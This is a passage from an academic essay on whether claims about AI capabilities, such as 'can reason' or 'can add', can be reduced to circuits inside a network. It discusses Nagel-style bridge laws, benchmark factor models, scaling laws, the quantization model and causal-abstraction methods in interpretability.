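Freiesleben prefers this account partly because it does not require reasoning to exist as a real attribute inside a model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's rival account does, because it holds that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben argues that research on circuits does not yet meet this requirement, because it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is, and has yet to show robust links between internal structures and complex capabilities.

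The choice between these accounts affects which bridge laws are possible. A law that identifies reasoning with a circuit assumes that reasoning is something in the model. Someone who follows Freiesleben could accept a weaker law that only correlates the two and still derive patterns of scores from it, but would have no grounds for identifying reasoning with the circuit.

Psychology has fewer finished networks than this proposal might suggest. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a network in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The theory of human abilities is better supported than most, but the evidence for it comes from people rather than AI systems.

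### Labels as everyday psychology

Most readers of the sentence "the model can reason" have never heard of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They take the word to mean what it would mean if applied to a colleague. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that this everyday understanding of the mind, known as folk psychology, is itself a theory. People explain and predict each other's behavior by referring to beliefs and desires, which makes sense only if they rely on laws that connect the two. Slightly simplified, two of Churchland's examples are:

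- If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q.
- If x desires that p, believes that q would bring about p, and is able to bring about q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, x brings about q.

Churchland compares these psychological laws with the physical law that if x has mass m and experiences a net force f, then x accelerates at f/m. The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the psychological laws on relations between propositions, such as entailment. Both kinds of law give their terms meaning.

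If that is right, an evaluator who describes a model as reasoning is using a ready-made theory. Churchland thinks this theory is probably false, because it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning and has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. Churchland therefore expects neuroscience to replace folk psychology rather than reduce it.

Folk psychology also explains little about capabilities. Ability appears in the second law only as the condition "is able to bring about q". Neither law specifies which other abilities someone with a given ability will have, or when an ability will fail. Churchland lists differences in intelligence among the things that folk psychology cannot explain.

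Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman object that people do not need a theory to predict each other. Instead, people imagine themselves in the other person's situation and notice what they would do. If so, evaluators may have no laws to carry over, only a habit of using their own minds as a stand-in for someone else's. That habit would be least reliable when the test taker works differently from a person. For example, someone who understands the standard false-belief stories would expect to understand Ullman's altered versions too, but that expectation is wrong for GPT-3.

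Whichever side is right about people, evaluators would need separate evidence that the expectations hold for models.

### Laws and effects

Even if evaluators established a set of laws about reasoning, they might not explain anything. Cummins argues in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000) that laws in psychology describe what happens without explaining why. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to make. Saying that someone misheard a consonant because of the McGurk effect doesn't explain the mistake, since the effect is just the fact that people mishear in this way. Cummins compares such explanations to Molière's joke about doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

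On this view, psychological laws are effects, which are things to be explained. These laws hold only for certain kinds of systems, because of how those systems are built. An effect can still be useful for prediction. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions.

"The network got the sum right because it can add" sounds much like the doctors' answer, but that doesn't prevent the claim from being reduced. In Nagel's model, the reduced laws are the conclusion of an argument, and the conclusion states what is to be explained. Cummins disagrees with him about how to explain it, and appeals to a system's parts and organization instead of deducing it from more general laws. The distinction between explanations and effects to be explained does affect how much a reduction would preserve. Thermodynamics continued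 to explain things after its reduction, but if capability claims only describe effects, they have no explanations of their own to preserve.

Cummins also distinguishes a system's capacities from the side effects of how it exercises them. Two machines might both have the capacity to multiply, one using the method children learn at school and the other using repeated addition. The second would take about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the first would not. Nobody would build a theory just to explain this side effect, but it can reveal which method a machine uses.

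The missed carries of the five-digit addition network are a side effect in this sense. If the reduced theory contains only "can add", many different circuits would account for it equally well. A theory that also includes the pattern of errors is harder to derive, and deriving it would be better evidence for the circuit.

### The generalizations behind "can reason"

The table lists generalizations that would give "can reason" the content of a small theory. Most come from the network Freiesleben describes, and the one about wording comes from Harding and Sharadin's test for trying.

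| Generalization | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|
| A model that can reason solves new syllogisms, sequences and planning problems. | Good: some studies report extremely high scores, though models may have seen some test items in training. |
| Its answers do not depend on irrelevant wording. | Mixed: changing the prompt often changes performance. |
| It does about equally well on independently built tests of the same task. | Limited: researchers have only recently begun to pay attention to this. |
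| It also has a good working memory. | Unfavorable: some studies suggest the opposite. |
| Its reasoning score is unrelated to its emotional intelligence. | Borrowed: the expectation comes from research on people. |
| Its score predicts how well it does practical work, such as filling in tax forms. | Open: evaluators have to check this for each kind of work. |

The best-supported generalization is the one closest to a summary of scores. The evidence is weaker for generalizations that would make reasoning more than success on a set of tasks. Every entry is also an effect in Cummins's sense, since none explains why a model reasons well. The general factor *g* is a possible explanation of the correlations, but its status is disputed. The entries about working memory and emotional intelligence describe correlations across many models, so facts about a circuit in a single model could not entail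 them.

"Can reason" is thus the outline of a theory, and several of its laws are borrowed from research on people. "Adds modulo 113" is a single well-established law with no theory around it, but it is the better candidate for Nagel's kind of reduction because one experimental law is enough for a derivation.

### Reduction without a full theory

In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a model of reduction whose conditions Jacquette (2014) quotes in *Algebra of Theoretical Term Reductions in the Sciences*. If theory T₁ can explain all the observations available at the time that T₂ can explain, and is no more complex, then scientists may drop T₂ and every term that only T₂ used. The model requires neither bridge laws nor a derivation of T₂'s laws, because the two theories are connected only through the observations they explain. Schaffner, in *Approaches to Reduction*, calls this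 an indirect reduction, in contrast to Nagel's direct kind.

This suits a field whose higher-level claims are loose. For the five-digit addition network, the observations are its answers. "Can add" accounts for the correct ones, and the circuit accounts for those as well as for the failure on 445 + 555. The circuit therefore explains more, and nobody has to turn "can add" into a precise law first. The price is that Kemeny and Oppenheim's procedure ends with dropping the label, whereas Nagel's would have kept it. (According to Jacquette, they hesitated to eliminate superfluous terms altogether.)

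The condition about complexity is harder to meet, since "can add" takes two words and a circuit may take pages to describe. A more lenient version allows the reducing theory to be more complex if it explains proportionately more, so that it is at least as well "systematized". But Kemeny and Oppenheim never clearly defined systematization, as *On the concept of systematization in the Kemeny-Oppenheim approach to intertheoretical reduction* (2024) points out. The definition matters because the complete table of outputs that was a problem for Nagel's model also covers every observation, and only the demand for systematization could rule it out. Proof length, as Gross and colleagues used it, is one possible measure of systematization.

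Kemeny and Oppenheim counted a smaller vocabulary as a sign of progress, but Jacquette objects that a theory can save words by using one word in several senses. For example, someone could shorten the description of a circuit by calling every neuron a "detector", however differently the neurons behaved. Jacquette concludes that philosophers should either abandon the model or rebuild it to take account of what terms mean. A rebuilt version would have to compare the meanings of terms across theories, which is much of what bridge laws do in Nagel's model.

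The model also assumes that people can describe the observations without relying on either theory. This is easy for addition, where the observation is a string of digits. For reasoning, someone has to judge whether an argument is good, and that judgment already uses the concept of reasoning, which the reduction was supposed to avoid.

The philosophers of biology William Wimsatt and David Hull objected that Nagel's model is too narrow because it covers only theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the objection, biology and neuroscience seem to be candidates for reduction but have few full-fledged theories, so an adequate account should also cover less ambitious things, such as models of particular systems.

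The objection is weaker against Nagel's own text than against the textbook version of his view. Nagel used headaches as an example, writing that once scientists know the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they will have explained why headaches occur. Nobody has a theory of headaches in the sense that physicists have a theory of heat. So if headaches can be reduced, the lack of a theory of addition does not prevent addition from being reduced.

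Under Wimsatt and Hull's proposal, researchers studying a label like "can reason" could compare a model of the task with a model of the circuit without having to find laws first. For addition, the model of the task might be the school method of carrying, and the comparison would show where the network departs from it. But researchers would need a new standard of success, because two models can match only in part, while a deduction either works or does not.

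They would also need a model of the task that does not come from the circuit. Cummins uses chess to show how hard this can be. No single rule gives the intelligent move for each position, because good players choose different moves and the same player may choose differently on another day. In practice, the only way to specify the capacity is to write a program that plays chess. Anyone who specified reasoning this way would already be committed to one explanation of it and would have no neutral description to compare with a network's circuit.

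## Do regularities across many models supply the missing laws?

The closest things to laws in research on capabilities are claims about many models at once. Some are equations with measured constants, and researchers have used them to predict the scores of models that were not used to fit them. Factor models summarize many benchmark scores by a few underlying quantities. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

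### Factors behind benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured this tendency in 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. The benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such combination, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

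Within a family, these components depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where S is a model's score on a component, C is compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same amount to S. A further equation turns S into an error rate on a harder task. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

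The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI maintains, compresses capability into a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b))).

Here C(m) is the capability of model m, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, α(b) is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

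Later work supports the ranking. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar model to results on individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. But Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and don't believe it can capture everything a model can do. Some Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

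Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, keep more of the detail. They rate how much each test item demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and knowledge of a subject. The resulting battery contains 16,108 rated items from 20 benchmarks (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *ADeLe v1.0*). Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to profile each model's abilities and predict which items it will get right. This is closer to a law about a single model than the Epoch index is, because written rubrics define the scales independently of how other models perform. A circuit might explain why a model starts to fail at a certain level of demand.

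The evidence for a general factor is less clear than the high percentages suggest. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. However, the separate factors without a general one predicted them almost as well, but fit the correlations between benchmarks less closely. Developers had also made many of the models by adapting or merging a small number of originals, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

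Models with the same score may have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Models with similar accuracy succeeded on different items, partly because some did better when the correct answer was of a particular kind. Removing the effect of this tendency from the scores moved some models hundreds of places in the ranking.

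### Differences between models and the workings of one model

A factor describes how models differ from each other, while a circuit describes how one model works. Psychologists face the same gap when they study people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor found by comparing people need not exist inside any of them.

They imagine Einstein trying to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. Einstein reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of the steps. It helps explain why Einstein gets a higher score than someone else, but an account of how Einstein arrived at 13 can be complete without it.

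A factor that shows up in a group need not be present in the individuals. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which each simulated person had their own factor structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When the researchers compared the whole group at a single point in time, a model with just one or two factors still fit extremely well.

Height is a more favorable case, because a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. A person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. To investigate whether intelligence behaves like height, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 adults nine tests of speed and memory on about 100 days each. They wanted to know whether a person who did unusually well on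 one test on a given day also did unusually well on the others that day.

A person's scores on the nine tests rose and fell together much less than comparisons between people would suggest. One measure of how evenly the tests share a common factor, which has a maximum of 3, was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for changes within a person. The within-person figure dropped to 1.06 after Schmiedek and colleagues removed gradual trends such as improvement with practice. They also used the correlations between people to predict each person's daily ups and downs. For almost all the tests, these predictions were no better than guessing the person's average every time.

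A comparable study of a language model would need something that varies within the model. Researchers could compare copies saved at different points in training, or disable different components and see whether the scores on all benchmarks fall together. If they did, the general factor would probably correspond to something the model uses for many tasks. If disabling each component lowered scores on different benchmarks, the factor could still be a real feature of the population of models. Models with more training compute might acquire more circuits of every kind, and so do better on everything without having any general ability inside them.

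The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least some of its members. If differences in intelligence cause differences in scores, changing one person's intelligence should change that person's score. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a person's position on a factor is relative to other people. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If someone else had cycled faster, Nibali would not have worn it, even if his own race had been the same. Borsboom doesn't find this interpretation of factors attractive but argues that it is logically possible.

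Values on the Epoch index also have meaning only relative to one another, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Suppose a researcher had derived all of GPT-5's benchmark scores from its circuits. To derive GPT-5's place on the index, the researcher would still need each benchmark's difficulty, which Epoch estimates from the scores of many models. Nagel's model permits auxiliary assumptions of this kind, but the circuits would explain only GPT-5's scores.

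*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how Ruan and colleagues equate a model's capabilities with the components they found. This raises a related problem, because each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores and so cannot also cause those scores.

Circuits could still explain a factor if researchers studied them in many models. Borsboom and colleagues say that a set of mental processes "realizes" a factor if the processes produce the pattern of differences that the factor describes. The processes may vary from person to person. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same test item because one has trouble remembering patterns and the other has trouble imagining rotations. Explaining the factor would then mean explaining how different processes, or circuits, produce such orderly differences in scores.

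### From single tokens to whole tasks

Scaling laws are also about populations, but compute and model size are properties that each model has regardless of the others. The laws usually predict a language model's loss, which is the average of −log p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Ruan and colleagues list two common forms:

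loss(C) = c/C^γ + h

loss(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and C is approximately 6ND. Researchers estimate the constants by training models of different sizes. The constants h and e stand for the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became.

These laws are general, quantitative and easy to test, which makes them good candidates for a reduced theory. However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, and people who say a model "can add" don't mean that its average loss is low. Benchmark scores are closer to capabilities but follow less dependable trends. Hardy and colleagues estimated how consistently performance rises with model size across benchmarks, architectures and contributors. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor.

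A simple derivation connects success on single tokens with success on a task. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that it counts as correct only if every token is right, and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

task accuracy = p^L.

For a ten-token answer, raising p, the probability that each token is correct, from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.99 raises task accuracy from 0.11 to 0.35 and then to 0.90. An evaluator who looked only at task accuracy might think that the largest models had suddenly acquired a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) suggested that reported "emergent" abilities are artifacts of the metric, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Ruan and colleagues found that several of these abilities improve along a smooth curve, which they could predict from models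 weaker than Llama-2 7B.

The bridge law in this derivation is the scoring rule, which defines "the model solves the task" as all L tokens matching the answer key. The rule is a convention, like the rule that a network's answer is the one with the largest logit. It does not suit every task, because a model that writes out its reasoning may correct an early mistake and still reach the right answer.

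Independence is an empirical assumption, and it can fail even in addition. A model that misses the carry from the units column in 45 + 55 will answer 90 instead of 100, so a single mistake makes both the tens and hundreds digits wrong. Mixing easy and hard questions also breaks independence. If p is 1 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half, the average is 0.9, and the formula gives a task accuracy of 0.35. The true accuracy is the average of 1 and 0.11, or about 0.55.

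For ten-token answers, the same accuracy per token is compatible with very different results on the task:

| Accuracy per token | Errors spread over as many answers as possible | Independent errors | Errors always in the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the last column, task accuracy rises exactly as gradually as accuracy per token. The formula therefore explains a sudden improvement only if errors are roughly independent.

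The argument derives one description of behavior from another, using no premises about circuits, so it does not reduce a capability to anything inside the model. Knowing the circuit could still improve the derivation by showing which errors have a common cause. If researchers knew that one component handles the carry for several digits, they could replace the assumption that errors are independent with a more accurate one.

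### From discrete skills to scaling laws

Michaud and colleagues approach scaling laws from the other direction and try to derive them from what networks learn. They suppose that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and models learn the most useful ones first. The fraction of tokens that require the k-th quantum follows a power law:

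f(k) ∝ k^−(α+1).

To keep the derivation simple, they assume that each token depends on only one quantum. The average loss on the tokens that need it is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has

loss(n) = a + (b − a) · [f(n+1) + f(n+2) + …].

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need a quantum the model has not learned. Replacing the sum by an integral shows that it is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so

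loss(N) − a ∝ N^−α.

This is a scaling law for model size. A similar argument gives one for training data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, rare quanta require more data, and the exponent becomes α/(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the networks or their training sets grew, the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, generally the common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts.

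Real language models fit less well. The exponent was 0.083 for the six smallest of the seven Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues tested, so a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 17%. The largest model did not follow this trend. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation.

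They define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module", so each should correspond to a circuit. To look for quanta, they grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well by gradient, the direction of weight change that would most affect the loss on a token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model may be using the same parts to predict them. One group consisted of tokens that continued a number sequence by counting up. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

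Michaud and colleagues did not match any of these groups to a circuit, and they say the groups do not explain how the model performs the skills. The most promising candidates they mention for such a circuit are induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Olsson and colleagues found these heads in a range of language models and observed that they form abruptly during training. For the other quanta, the derivation relies on circuits that Michaud and colleagues posited but did not observe. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues had measured the circuit before anyone used it as a premise.

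Later work has found mixed support for the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence and the two exponents are equal. This seems to agree better with published scaling laws. But if a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, both theories predict that larger models do no better, which is clearly false. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the original theory to cases where text is scarce. Model size and the amount of distinct text both limit how many skills a model can learn, so a larger model helps less in these cases.

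One weakness of the theory is that it assumes a power law in order to derive one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead derives the power law from an assumption about the barriers a network must overcome to find better algorithms. Other explanations, some listed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), rely on statistical properties of the training data and do not require discrete skills. Since such different theories lead to the same law, the law is weak evidence for any one of them. More detailed observations could help decide between them. For example, *Neural Dynamics* cites a study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues broke down the loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had concealed.

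If researchers matched the quanta to circuits, they could explain a scaling law by counting the circuits in models of each size. They would still need to know which quanta a particular capability uses. According to the theory, a capability should appear suddenly as models grow if it depends on a single quantum or on several with similar frequencies, and should improve gradually if it depends on quanta with very different frequencies. The scaling law alone does not show which of these descriptions fits addition.

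## Are the mappings used in interpretability research bridge laws?

Whether a network adds by one method or by many tricks depends on its internal workings, which researchers usually describe in terms that do not appear among its weights and activations. They might report that one component holds the carry, or that a layer stores the sum of the first two numbers. To support such a report, they map states of the network to the variables of an algorithm. This mapping resembles one of Nagel's bridge laws because it connects the vocabularies of two descriptions. The only bridge law in the derivation for modular addition concerned the network's output, and it is harder to tell whether a mapping of internal states is correct.

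### How causal abstraction works

Causal abstraction is the theory behind many of these mappings. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them from one another. The variables of the low-level model are activations, while those of the high-level model are quantities such as the carry. A mapping τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. A second mapping, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require that for every intervention i to which ω applies,

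τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm. The bridge law for temperature meets this condition. Doubling the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a sealed container and then converting it to a temperature gives the same answer as doubling the temperature directly, and the pressure doubles either way.

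Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z:

1. Propose an algorithm. It first computes s = x + y and then adds z.
2. Choose a location L in the network that might store s.
3. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but give s the value that it has for (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L stores s, the network should also answer 12.

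This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an exact prediction attached. One swap is not enough, however, because the network in this example would also answer 12 if L stored x + z or y + z. Taking the replacement from a run on (4, 7, 9) instead tells the possibilities apart:

| What L stores | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
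|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If both inputs in every pair were the same, the swaps would change nothing and the score would be ordinary accuracy, so only swaps between different inputs provide information about the inside of the network.

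Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They used distributed alignment search because networks rarely represent each variable in separate neurons. This method treats a layer's activations as a point in a high-dimensional space and rotates the axes of that space. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network, until swapping the values along some of the new axes produces the answers that the algorithm predicts.

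Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be located separately. By layer 11, only the total could be. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network stores x + y was only partly accurate. It was still more accurate than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

The hypothesis that L stores x + y + z got a perfect score at every layer, including layers where the network had not yet added anything. If a swap replaces everything that affects the answer, the network answers the question that the replacement values came from. A perfect score for this "trivial model" therefore shows only that the network adds, which an evaluator already knew.

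Hypotheses that claim more about the inside of a network have more chances to fail. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that predicts the results of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, which we can't tell from the score alone. They combine algorithms, using each one for the inputs on which it works and the trivial model for the rest. In one comparison on a logic task with 64 inputs, single algorithms perfectly explained at most half of the inputs, while a combination perfectly explained 75%. A derivation in Nagel's sense could use such a result if it specified which inputs each algorithm covers.

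### Causal abstraction as explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that this relation is what it means for a system to implement a computation. They start from the view that computational explanations are causal explanations, and that a causal explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm that abstracts a network does this because people can use it to predict, in terms they understand, the effects of changing the network's internal states.

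Their main example is a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. The test taker sees two pairs of shapes and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in the first pair, then those in the second, and finally the two results. Earlier work had found no groups of neurons in a trained network that corresponded to these steps. But after the activations in a layer were rotated, the algorithm was a causal abstraction of the network.

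Geiger and colleagues also use the algorithm to explain what the network's internal states represent. A state represents that the second pair matches if it carries this information, the network uses the information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Researchers can make it wrong by setting it to "different" when the shapes match, and the network then gives the wrong answer. This shows more than a correlation between the state and a property of the input.

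The test can also distinguish between networks. In the 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, based on the early transformer BERT, answered 88% of a difficult test set correctly, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm based on logic. The other, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly and showed no such match.

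### Many explanations of one network

If a mapping is to serve as a bridge law, it matters whether other mappings would pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with a network that computes XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

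The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found 45,543 ways of assigning logical operations to the neurons in these circuits that fit the neurons' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for the algorithms' variables. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

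Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, because they attribute different operations to the network or put the same operation in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

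XOR is an extreme case, because its four combinations of inputs provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. The test for circuits was also lenient, because it ran each circuit by itself. A stricter test that Méloux and colleagues discuss also checks whether the parts left out of the circuit affect the network's behavior, and this might exclude some of the 85. But the problem also occurs in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

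They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. Nagel required bridge laws to be well established. A mapping with a perfect score is not well established if 158 others score the same.

### A mapping for every algorithm

A more serious problem arises when researchers allow mappings more complicated than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that for every possible output each layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

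The first two assumptions help explain why the result holds. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network ever does so. After a swap, the mapping can select a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs. Sarkar's objection to Nagel was similar, since a derivation does not need the circuit if its premises include a complete table of outputs.

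The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such mappings for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's single internal variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned.

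With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained networks of every size, which still had random weights. It also matched trained versions of the two smallest models to some extent, though these had never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping scored nearly perfectly throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that perform the task. A perfect score with an unrestricted mapping is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it has the capability.

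Not every algorithm was easy to match. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that just copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed at around 50% with every type of mapping. They suspect that even their most flexible mapping was not flexible enough.

### Which mappings to allow

One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, a linear mapping's score rose during training roughly as the largest model learned the task, as one would expect if the mapping revealed something about the model. Many researchers already restrict themselves to linear mappings. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a paper on how Llama adds, searches for the algorithm's variables only in linear subspaces.

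The rule is hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they cannot give a formal reason. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even this mapping may have learned part of the task. Some small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, store sequences in a way that no linear mapping captures, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

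Another response is to test the mapping on inputs that differ from those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear mapping worked on new sentences containing names used in training, but failed when the names were also new. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. This test seems more useful than a ban on non-linear mappings, because researchers can use it without knowing in advance how networks store information.

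Geiger and colleagues combine the two responses. They accept that, if any mapping is allowed, a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, already holds the final answer. The circuit has no variable for the second pair, but one can work out whether that pair matches by checking whether D₁ and D₂ agree:

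| First pair matches (D₁) | Pairs are alike (D₂) | D₁ and D₂ agree | Second pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are identical, so a mapping can turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But the interventions are awkward. To make the circuit act as if the first pair matched, a researcher has to set D₁ to "yes" and rewire D₂ to depend only on the second pair.

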